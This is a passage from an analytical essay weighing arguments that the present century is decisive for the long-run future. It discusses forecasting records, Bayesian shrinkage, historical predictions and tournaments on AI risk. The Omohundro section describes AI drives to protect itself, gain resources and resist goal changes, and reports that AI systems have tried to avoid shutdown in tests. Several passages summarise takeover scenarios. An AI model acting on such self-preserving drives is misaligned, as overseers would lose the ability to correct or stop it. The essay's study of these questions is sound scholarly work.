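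Lewis prefers to give a single best guess and an estimate of how easily it would change. Suppose you give heads a 50% chance for two coins, one you know to be fair and one whose bias could be anything. After ten heads in a row, you would still give the first coin 50%, but on Laplace's rule you would give the second 92%. MacAskill's "very unstable" credence in the hinge hypothesis is more like your credence about the second coin. Giving both the guess and the estimate lets a reader take a view while admitting that a few more hours of thought might overturn it, and it suggests where that thought would be most useful.

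### Whether acting requires a number

A person who declines to name a probability still has to act. A donor with a thousand pounds who suspends judgement must still choose whether to spend it on reducing the risks from AI, invest it for later or give it to someone else. Several defenders of precise credences conclude that the donor is relying on a number anyway and would do better to state it. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, quotes the writer Nate Soares: "When the gun is pressed against your temple, you cash out your credences."

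But we can't infer an exact probability from a choice. Suppose that giving to AI safety is better than investing only if the probability of the hinge hypothesis is above 2%. Someone who gives is then acting as if it is above 2%, which is consistent with both 3% and 60%. Even this inference assumes that the donor is trying to maximise expected value. DiGiovanni adds that having to choose doesn't create a reason for either choice. A traveller at an unmarked fork has to go left or right, but this gives her no evidence about which way leads to the town.

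A more technical objection is that people who treat options as incomparable can lose money for nothing. Suppose you can't rank a holiday against a painting, even with £10 added to the holiday. You might swap the holiday plus £10 for the painting, then swap the painting for the holiday alone, and end up £10 poorer. DiGiovanni replies that this happens only if you ignore your earlier choices when making later ones. Someone who remembers having had the extra £10 can refuse the second swap.

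Lewis defends precise probabilities on practical grounds. In December 2017 he guessed, after almost no research, that there was a 10% chance that another EU country would, within about a year, schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro. None did. Someone who instead gave a range that included probabilities above 50% would have had no basis for accepting an even-money bet against such a referendum being scheduled, and would have missed a good opportunity. Forecasters' quick guesses are generally better than chance, and Lewis thinks that guesses about the long run differ from these only in degree.

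This is good evidence that rough numbers are useful, but weaker evidence that they are useful for questions about the long-run future. Lewis admits that he relied mostly on how rarely such referendums happen, and nobody has a comparable frequency for hinges of history. DiGiovanni also points out that the possibilities we think of may be a biased sample, for instance because we notice the interesting ones. If so, our guesses could be consistently wrong in the same direction without anyone ever finding out.

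### Shrinking an unreliable estimate

Ten years before he gave his own estimate for the most important century, Karnofsky (2011) argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* that an expected value estimate for a charity needs to be combined with a prior about how good charities usually are. He was then at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was worried about people who multiplied a string of guesses together and donated wherever the product was largest.

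In the simplest case, both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, and the prior has a mean of 0. The adjusted estimate is then

estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and someone estimates that a charity scores 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted score is 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted score is 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or about 0.1. Someone who takes both estimates at face value will treat the two charities as equally good, although one of them has been shown to be almost nothing but noise. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* makes a similar complaint about methods that give a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one the same expected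 value.

The same method applies to an estimate of a Bayes factor, measured in powers of ten. Suppose informal arguments typically have factors within about one power of ten of 1, in either direction. A reader judges that an argument has a factor of 10 million, or seven powers of ten. If judgements like this are usually off by one power of ten, the adjusted figure is 3.5 powers, or a factor of about 3,200. If they are usually off by three powers, the adjusted figure is 0.7 powers, or a factor of about 5.

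Karnofsky's adjustment still requires knowing how large the error is, and a reader who can't judge an argument's strength may not be able to judge that either. He thought that people could rarely make the adjustment well by explicit calculation. The result also depends on the bell curve. If a few charities, or a few arguments, are vastly better than the rest, a very high estimate is more likely to be one of the real exceptions and should shrink less. But the formula does show why a bold conclusion can't make up for unreliable reasoning. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, while an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks even further, to about 0.01.

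### Popper's objection to predicting history

A more radical critic would say that such arguments have no strength to estimate. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of human history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and no scientific method can predict future discoveries.

Masrani uses this argument against longtermists in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's Comet in 2061 because the laws of gravity will still hold. Forecasts about AI rely on trends, such as the growth of computing power, and trends stop. Masrani compares people who extend trends indefinitely to a parent who sees a child grow a foot in its first year and two in its second, and expects the child to be fifty feet tall at fifty.

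Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected to an earlier essay by Masrani. Daniel argued that some long-range prediction is possible, because climate scientists make useful predictions about 2100. He added that we can predict what will happen if a trend continues, without claiming that it will. He also thought that forecasting dangerous AI is harder than forecasting the climate but not a different kind of problem. Masrani answered that it is a different kind of problem, because climate science rests on physical laws.

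Daniel's argument is stronger. The greenhouse effect is a law, but the temperature in 2100 also depends on how much carbon people emit, which depends on politics and future inventions. Climate scientists therefore forecast the temperature for several levels of emissions.

Popper's argument also doesn't rule out assigning probabilities to future discoveries. We can think it likely that someone will make a discovery even though we can't describe it in detail without making it now. A drug company doesn't know which of its experiments will succeed, yet it can estimate how many will. Popper said that his argument allowed predictions of what would happen under certain conditions.

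Giving up on such probabilities wouldn't show that the hinge hypothesis is improbable. Masrani dismisses the prediction that artificial general intelligence will arrive within 50 years as nonsensical, but anyone confident that it won't is also predicting the growth of knowledge. The point about trends is more useful, because it gives a reason to distrust any argument for a lock-in that depends on several trends continuing for centuries.

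### Whether a small credence is enough

The strength of these arguments may not matter much in practice. If the future could be vast, even a small chance of influencing it might outweigh everything else, and the arguments would then only need to show that the hinge hypothesis is possible.

Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* tests this with a model in which our influence fades. A donor can spend $1 million on vitamin supplements, which produces about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing the risk of extinction over the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately assumes that the second option reduces the risk by only 2 in 100 trillion. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of the work humanity will do in those thousand years, and the assumed reduction is a hundredth of that fraction. In each later year, there is some chance *r* that an unrelated event will cancel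 the difference the donor made, for example by wiping humanity out anyway.

In the simplest version, the expected benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of each year of survival and divided by *r*. With a constant population of 10 billion healthy people, reducing extinction risk is the donor's better option only if *r* is below 1 in 50 million, which means the difference lasts more than 50 million years on average. But if humanity starts spreading through space at a tenth of the speed of light, Tarsney finds that *r* need only be below about 1 in 7,400. The highest published estimate of extinction risk that Tarsney cites, a 50% chance within a century, is equivalent to about 1 in 145 a year. If the risk stayed that high permanently, the supplements would have a much larger expected benefit.

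The informal argument that the danger will later fall, as in the Time of Perils view, therefore returns as a guess about *r*. This guess matters enormously because the settled volume of space grows with the cube of time, so a difference that lasts ten times as long is worth roughly 10,000 times as much. Someone who thought the longer duration only 1% likely would still expect about 100 times as much value from that 1% as from everything else. Tarsney concludes that the longtermist option looks strong for anyone willing to rely on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but that on some plausible views of the world its case depends almost completely on such probabilities.

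The philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and David Thorstad disagree about how freely one may rely on such probabilities. Thorstad argued in a paper that the Time of Perils hypothesis is probably false, and that this may undermine the case for reducing existential risk. Chappell replied that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous, so Thorstad would need to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, not just probably false.

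Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that nobody has justified giving the Time of Perils hypothesis a 1% probability. Anyone can invent a hypothesis with huge stakes, such as one on which a dictator tortures everyone for a very long time, and he would give some of these a probability below 1 in 10^100. The Time of Perils hypothesis is more plausible than that, but the versions behind the largest estimates of value require that existential risk is now around 10–20% a century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years or longer. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability anywhere near 1%. He also warns against making the same move repeatedly, because three separate 1% chances multiply to one in a million.

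Chappell replied in the comments that he was only explaining how expected value works, and that the 1% was an illustration for readers who already found it reasonable. He is right that it is a mistake to pick the most likely model and ignore the rest, but this doesn't support the 1% figure. If four claims each had a 30% chance, given the ones before, their joint probability would be 0.8%, close to Chappell's figure. At 3% each, it would be less than one in a million.

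Raising the hinge hypothesis from the prior in MacAskill's chapter to even 1% would take a Bayes factor of about a million. An argument with the factor of 3.6 worked out above would raise that prior only to about 1 in 28 million, and a donor would have to decide whether to base a donation on so small a chance. The same argument would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 280, and a donor might reasonably act on that.

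## Historical record: how earlier long-range arguments turned out

The share of past arguments about the long run that had false conclusions is a different quantity from the false-positive rate. In the medical example, 30% of healthy patients test positive, but 57% of the patients who test positive are healthy, and the second figure depends on how common the disease is. Similarly, the share of past arguments that failed depends on how often people argue for false claims, as well as on how easily a false claim attracts a convincing argument. Replacing guesses about the false-positive rate with evidence would require a list, which nobody has, of false claims about the long run, including those for which nobody ever found a good argument.

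Past cases can still show which kinds of support tend to go with true conclusions. There are enough data on forecasts of up to 25 years to calculate how often they were right.

### Three famous arguments about AI

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, list six ways of arriving at a prediction: causal models, as in physics; non-causal models, which extend a trend such as the doubling of transistors on a chip; the outside view, which groups a case with similar ones; philosophical argument; expert judgement; and non-expert judgement. They also sort predictions by content into four types: dates and outcomes; scenarios (if one thing happens, another will follow); plans for building something; and general issues, such as claims that AI is impossible or that it will tend to be dangerous. On this scheme, the Value Lock-In view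 is mainly a scenario that rests on philosophical argument and expert judgement.

Experts have been bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'. Over a third of the dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. If people predict "about twenty years" whatever the decade, their prediction is very weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

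Expertise could also mislead on broader questions. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought ten researchers could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Some of them had built working computers, and their plan broke the problem into sensible parts. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy and predicted that its early successes would lead to disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a careful reader at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, even though Dreyfus's prediction proved more accurate.

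Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. He said that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, with context, and with the unconscious processes people use to recognise objects. But he also suggested that digital computers might be near their limit, and that intelligent machines would need different hardware. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2014 that he had gone too far, because computers had by then beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In 2026 that part of his argument looks much weaker still, because language models on digital computers handle ambiguity and context well. His criticism of the methods of 1965 has held up better, because programmers never solved these problems by writing out rules. The systems that succeeded learned from enormous amounts of text.

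A reader commenting on Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog version of the material on Dreyfus, called Dreyfus a stopped clock. If three-quarters of cases belong to one class, a program that always names that class will be right 75% of the time without having learned anything, and Dreyfus always predicted failure. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also explained why the programs would fail. That does make Dreyfus's success more impressive, since the difficulties he named could have turned out to be easy. But the reader is right that a single success can't establish how reliable a kind of argument is.

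In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and following written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, so that people outside took the replies for those of a Chinese speaker. He wouldn't understand any Chinese, so he concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't either. This puts no limit on what a computer can do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extract three predictions from the intuitions behind it:

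- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them might help people design AI. They counted this as correct, citing the field's move away from hand-written symbolic programs. But the move shows only that the old approach failed, and the builders of language models relied far more on data and computing power than on philosophy.
- Researchers who wrote symbolic programs were wrong to think their programs understood words such as "block", and would not succeed. This still looks right.
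- A team building AI from brain-like components would be likelier to succeed than one copying what the mind does on an ordinary computer. In 2014 it was too early to judge. If "components" means physical parts, the prediction has done badly, because programs on ordinary chips have passed versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. If it includes software loosely modelled on networks of neurons, it has done well.

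Searle's own conclusion remains as disputed as it was, because no performance by a computer could refute it.

The argument closest to the Value Lock-In view came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would develop the same "drives". A sufficiently intelligent chess program, for example, would protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, because all of these would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it was almost certainly true that such drives could emerge, but that the stronger claim, that they very probably would, needed extra assumptions. Many people don't seek power or try to become more rational, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee these drives. An AI system might also judge it too dangerous to turn itself into a strict maximiser, because it could lose something it valued.

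As of 2026, the weak form of Omohundro's argument looks sound, since researchers have seen AI systems try to avoid shutdown or replacement in tests. The strong form is still open because Omohundro had in mind systems much more capable than people, and nobody has yet observed one pursuing its own goals over a long period.

Armstrong and colleagues also took critics' failures as some support for their argument. People at conferences had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and the defenders had found a flaw each time. As with the search for alternatives to a physical theory, the strength of this evidence depends on how hard the critics had tried, and people improvising objections in a question session haven't searched very hard. The evidence is also weaker because the defenders themselves found the flaws.

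In the two cases we can check, the cautious version of the claim has done better than the bold one. Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would run into trouble but wrong about digital computers. Omohundro was right that these drives can appear, but no one has yet shown that they nearly always will. The hinge hypothesis depends on bold claims. The cautious claim that an AI system could lock in somebody's values is easy to accept, but it isn't enough to justify a credence of 10%.

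### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Three famous cases aren't enough to estimate a success rate, but a collection of ordinary forecasts might be. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such a collection to learn how accurately people had predicted events at least ten years away. He worked for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which relies on long-range forecasts when making grants. His main finding was that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

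Many forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts were precise, such as one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when it was about 6.1 billion. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide in 2000 at 380 parts per million, when it was about 370. Both were close, but they extended measured trends. The forecasters also hadn't said how confident they were, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident, as someone who claims 90% confidence but is right only half the time would be.

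There was also usually no simple rule to compare the forecasters with, so nobody could tell whether they had shown skill or just picked easy questions. Few forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, because the organisers had no plan to check. Muehlhauser knew of no high-profile study whose authors or funders had later scored its forecasts. He paid for a new analysis of old forecasts, but found that hard to learn from as well. He noted that believers in long-range forecasting tend to list a few brilliant successes, while sceptics list a few embarrassing failures.

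Better evidence arrived four years later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked specialists in world politics for thousands of forecasts in the 1980s and 1990s, and the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report the results for two kinds of question, whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power, having carried out at least one test explosion, and whether its borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

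The samples were small. Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, four of them experts on proliferation. In 1997, 34 people answered both the nuclear and the border questions, including eleven experts on proliferation and nine on borders. The answer turned out to be yes within 25 years for five of the 42 nuclear questions (Pakistan and North Korea in both rounds, and India in the first) and nine of the 40 border questions. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points.

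The scores below are Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For comparison, the third column shows the score for always giving the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question and horizon | Share that happened | Score for always giving that share | Experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
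| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts did very well. Twenty-five years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. In a commentary later the same year, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues measured how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. Their score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The nuclear experts' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97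 at 25, and the other forecasters' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to about 0.75.

In 1997, an anonymous expert wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them. The expert expected exceptions in South Asia, where nationalism would outweigh sanctions, and in North Korea, which the expert judged to be five to ten years from a bomb. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later. This informal argument was right, but the expert was also drawing on a good deal of evidence, since these countries' nuclear programmes were already under way.

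Expertise did not help at all with forecasts about borders. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for an outsider to miss something important. Daniel Treisman, another commentator, thinks that expertise helps where causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. Countries acquire nuclear weapons through a few well-understood steps, whereas borders can change for almost any reason.

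### What these forecasts were worth as evidence

Tetlock and colleagues report that when nuclear experts gave an event more than 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, and call this the false-positive rate. It corresponds to the 57% of positive medical tests that come from healthy patients, because it is the share of alarms that were false. Their counts also allow us to calculate the rate that a Bayes factor needs. The table leaves out forecasts of exactly 50% and combines all three horizons:

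| Forecasters | Above 50%, of forecasts for events that happened | Above 50%, of forecasts for events that didn't | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, experts | 51 of 69 (74%) | 15 of 789 (1.9%) | 39 |
| Nuclear, others | 46 of 111 (41%) | 37 of 1,683 (2.2%) | 19 |
| Borders, experts | 56 of 152 (37%) | 18 of 988 (1.8%) | 20 |
| Borders, others | 110 of 324 (34%) | 41 of 2,065 (2.0%) | 17 |

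So learning that one of these people thought an event more likely than not should have multiplied the odds of that event by between 17 and 39. This is several times stronger than the evidence from MacAskill's clinical trial, somewhat weaker than the factor of 100 from his guess about false alarms, and far weaker than a factor of 10 million. A factor of 39 would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 2,600. It would raise the priors of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 that several people reached before considering any particular technology to between 4% and 28%.

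These factors are probably too generous for arguments about the hinge. Tetlock deliberately chose slow-moving events to give the forecasters a fair chance, and many of the questions were easy. The large counts come from a few dozen people judging the same few countries, so one surprise would have affected many forecasts at once. The experts gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, and it came close. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the experts would have kept their advantage if Iran had succeeded, but say the advantage would have vanished quickly if that success had set off a chain reaction in the region and beyond.

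In 1997, nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years at 5%, and other forecasters put it at 13%. For 100 years, their estimates were 40% and 42%. No one used a nuclear weapon in combat in those 10 years, so the experts have the better record so far. But because the two groups gave nearly the same estimate for the century, knowing which one forecasts better doesn't help much with the longer question. Even the 10-year result is fragile, since a single nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have made the experts look worse than the other forecasters.

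### Malthus, Arrhenius and the burning atmosphere

MacAskill finds that arguments for the hinge lack three supports, one of which is a mechanism. The mechanisms in three older arguments varied widely in quality.

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best grow by a fixed amount in each such period. He calculated that after 225 years the population would have multiplied by 512 and the food by 10. He concluded that famine, disease and vice must hold the population down, and that the poor could never escape hardship for long. He took the doubling time from North America, where land was plentiful, and had almost no data behind his rule about food.

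By the end of those 225 years, in 2023, the world's population had grown about eightfold and people on average ate better than in 1798, so food production had grown at least as fast as Malthus thought possible. His larger mistake was to expect people to have more surviving children whenever they became better off. In one country after another, they became richer and had fewer. Many economic historians think that his mechanism described the centuries before him fairly well but stopped applying just as he published it, a change he could not have predicted from past evidence.

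The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had better support for his prediction, because physicists already knew that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and he could estimate how strongly from measurements of the radiation reaching the Earth from the Moon. In 1896 he calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. The best current estimate is about half that, 3°C, but he was right about the direction and rough size of an effect that nobody would observe for decades.

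He was much less accurate about the timing. In 1908 he thought industry might noticeably change the amount of carbon dioxide in the air within a few centuries. That amount has already risen by more than 40% since his calculation. The physics remained accurate because carbon dioxide absorbs radiation the same way in every century, but the amount of coal, oil and gas people burn depends on economics, politics and invention. Arguments for a lock-in of values depend heavily on such factors.

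Competent criticism can also reduce confidence in true conclusions as well as false ones. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström reported an experiment in which changing the amount of carbon dioxide in a tube barely affected how much radiation got through. Most scientists concluded that adding more to the air would make no difference to the climate. They had overlooked the thin upper layers of the atmosphere, where extra carbon dioxide still matters, and the idea that it could warm the planet remained unpopular for about half a century.

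The third argument concluded that a catastrophe would not happen. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely, so the physicists had to calculate. Hans Bethe recalled in 1991 that Emil Konopinski had shown igniting the atmosphere to be "incredibly impossible" (quoted in Today I Found Out, *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*). Bethe and Teller checked the result before the first bomb test in July 1945.

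Teller, Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the reasoning the following year. According to their report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, however hot it became. At the most dangerous temperature, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain. But reaching that temperature would have taken a bomb far larger than any then planned, and they thought a further effect would stop the reaction even then. They still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

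Countries have since set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. This is weaker evidence that the calculation was right than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been wrong. Later physicists gave us a better reason for confidence by measuring and understanding the reactions involved.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. In a 2001 mailing-list post, John Clark repeats a story from Bernard O'Keefe, who attended nearly all the American tests, that the designers expected 5 megatons if everything went perfectly and got more than 15. Other accounts put the expected yield at about 6 megatons. The explosion scattered radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

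The designers understood the mechanism well and had several years of test results. Their fuel contained two forms of lithium. They expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But under the very fast neutrons in the explosion, lithium-7 also produced tritium, which greatly increased the yield. The designers had left out this reaction because they thought it didn't matter.

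The atmospheric calculation could have gone wrong in the same way, since it too depended on nobody having missed an important reaction. Ord and colleagues warned about this kind of flaw. An error as large as Castle Bravo's would have exceeded the 1.6-fold margin, although the two numbers measure different things and the calculation had other margins. We can't conclude from these two cases that half of all such calculations fail, because people remember the atmospheric calculation for its high stakes and the Castle Bravo calculation because it went wrong.

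Castle Bravo's designers learned of their mistake within seconds and found the cause soon afterwards. The arguments for the hinge of history lack such feedback, so someone who leaves out an important factor when reasoning about the next thousand years may never find out.

### Earlier claims to live at a decisive moment

Around 240 BC, the adviser Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states while they were weak. In the historian Sima Qian's account, Li Si called this opportunity the one moment in ten thousand ages. By 221 BC the king had conquered them all and become the First Emperor. He decreed that his successors would number themselves from the second generation to the ten-thousandth.

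Li Si was right that his moment could have enormous long-run effects. Chinese governments kept the idea of a single empire, with a common script and appointed officials in place of local lords, for most of the next two thousand years. But he was wrong if he thought his own side would control what followed. The second emperor had him executed in 208 BC, and the dynasty fell about a year later. Qin's rulers had also tried to lock in their subjects' values, partly by burning books, but this failed quickly, and within a century the Han emperors were promoting Confucian scholars.

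Other claims were more plainly mistaken. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and tens of thousands of people believed him. After that date passed, his followers settled on 22 October 1844. His argument used precise numbers and made a definite prediction, but its premises didn't describe anything that could cause the event.

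A forecast by the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow is harder to judge. He said in 1960 that if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The race continued and nobody used one in war, so he was wrong to be certain. But the Cuban missile crisis came two years later, and a 30% chance might have been a reasonable estimate. As Tetlock and colleagues note about a later period, we see only one course of history, so we can't tell whether the risk was tiny or we were lucky.

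As with the periods on MacAskill's list, some of these alarms may have been only partly false. There is a good case that Li Si lived at one of the most important times in history, and at least a respectable one that Snow did. Few people in the past made the stricter claim that no other time would ever matter more. Li Si wanted to persuade a king to start a war, and he didn't need that claim to do it.

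### Why nobody can read a rate off the record

We know about these arguments because someone had a reason to preserve them. Sima Qian recorded Li Si's advice because Qin won. Advisers in the defeated states may have told their own kings that the moment had come, but hardly anyone would remember it now. Dreyfus is famous partly for being right about so much, and Miller for being so publicly wrong.

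This selection can greatly change the apparent record. Suppose people once made 100 serious arguments about the long run, and 10 had true conclusions. If we remember half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, about 53% of the arguments we know of will be correct. With those rates reversed, only about 1% will be. Predictions of human extinction are subject to a further bias, because no one would be left to record one that came true.

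Even with a complete list, people would disagree about which past arguments resemble the ones for the hinge. A sceptic would compare the Value Lock-In view with Miller's, since in both a sudden and final change comes within the believer's lifetime. A defender would compare it with Arrhenius's argument or the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, because AI is a real technology that engineers can study. Malthus might fit either comparison, because he had a mechanism but misjudged how people would respond. Considering only past arguments about AI doesn't settle the matter, because Dreyfus and Omohundro each combined a good point with an overconfident or unproven one. The choice of comparison matters even within Tetlock's study, where nearly half of the non-experts' nuclear alarms were false, against less than a quarter of the experts'.

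The forecasts with known outcomes also had to be short enough to check. The longest in Tetlock's data cover 25 years, and his forecasters' 100-year forecasts on nuclear war run until 2097. A larger tournament on threats to humanity took place in 2022, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that only the first set of questions has resolved. Accuracy on borders fell steeply within 25 years, so the accuracy rate for short forecasts probably overstates the rate for long ones.

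The hinge hypothesis may never be settled, because that would require comparing our influence with that of everyone who lives later, and nobody can yet do that even for Li Si's century. A lock-in of values would be easier to recognise, since people could see whether one group or one AI system had taken control. It would take them much longer to learn whether that control would last. The First Emperor's subjects, for example, could see that he had taken power but not how long his dynasty would survive.

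## Experiments: whether arguments move informed forecasters

If the arguments that AI poses a danger this century are strong evidence, capable sceptics should become noticeably less sceptical once they understand them. Philip Tetlock, who collected the 25-year forecasts, tested this with colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters worked on questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The superforecasters had excellent records in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known fairly soon. The experts, including 32 AI specialists, weren't a neutral sample of their fields, since about 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

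Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams within their own group, and later exchanged arguments with the other group. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together lead everyone to good predictions.

The organisers gave prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time. For questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicts the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters and scores higher for getting them right. This gives people a reason to understand views they don't share. But a forecaster who thinks everyone else is wrong about AI gains nothing if she turns out to be right.

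By the end, the two groups' median forecasts for 2100 were still far apart. The researcher Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the figures for AI, and the institute's research director gives the total in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' odds ÷ superforecasters' odds |
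|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The experts in the first two rows are the AI specialists. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

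The teams' written summaries show that they discussed both whether AI would become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and how one could happen. Those who thought extinction unlikely pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others answered that an AI system might improve itself until it found a way, for instance with engineered diseases or tiny machines, and that it might need to succeed only once. These were mostly informal arguments about systems that nobody had built.

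The groups also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, but that explains little of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the AI specialists at 6%. Hadshar compares these figures with the same people's forecasts of extinction caused by AI, which were 0.225% and 2%, and concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate. But the later question, as she quotes it, asked about extinction without specifying a cause. The medians for extinction from any cause had already been 1% and 6%, so the assumption may have changed little.

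Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters. The superforecasters evidently thought that an unlikely risk could deserve more money.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

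For eight weeks in April and May 2023 they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Matthews (2024) explains that this meant either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years or more, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy less than 1% of its present size. The medians were as follows:

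| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each person spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

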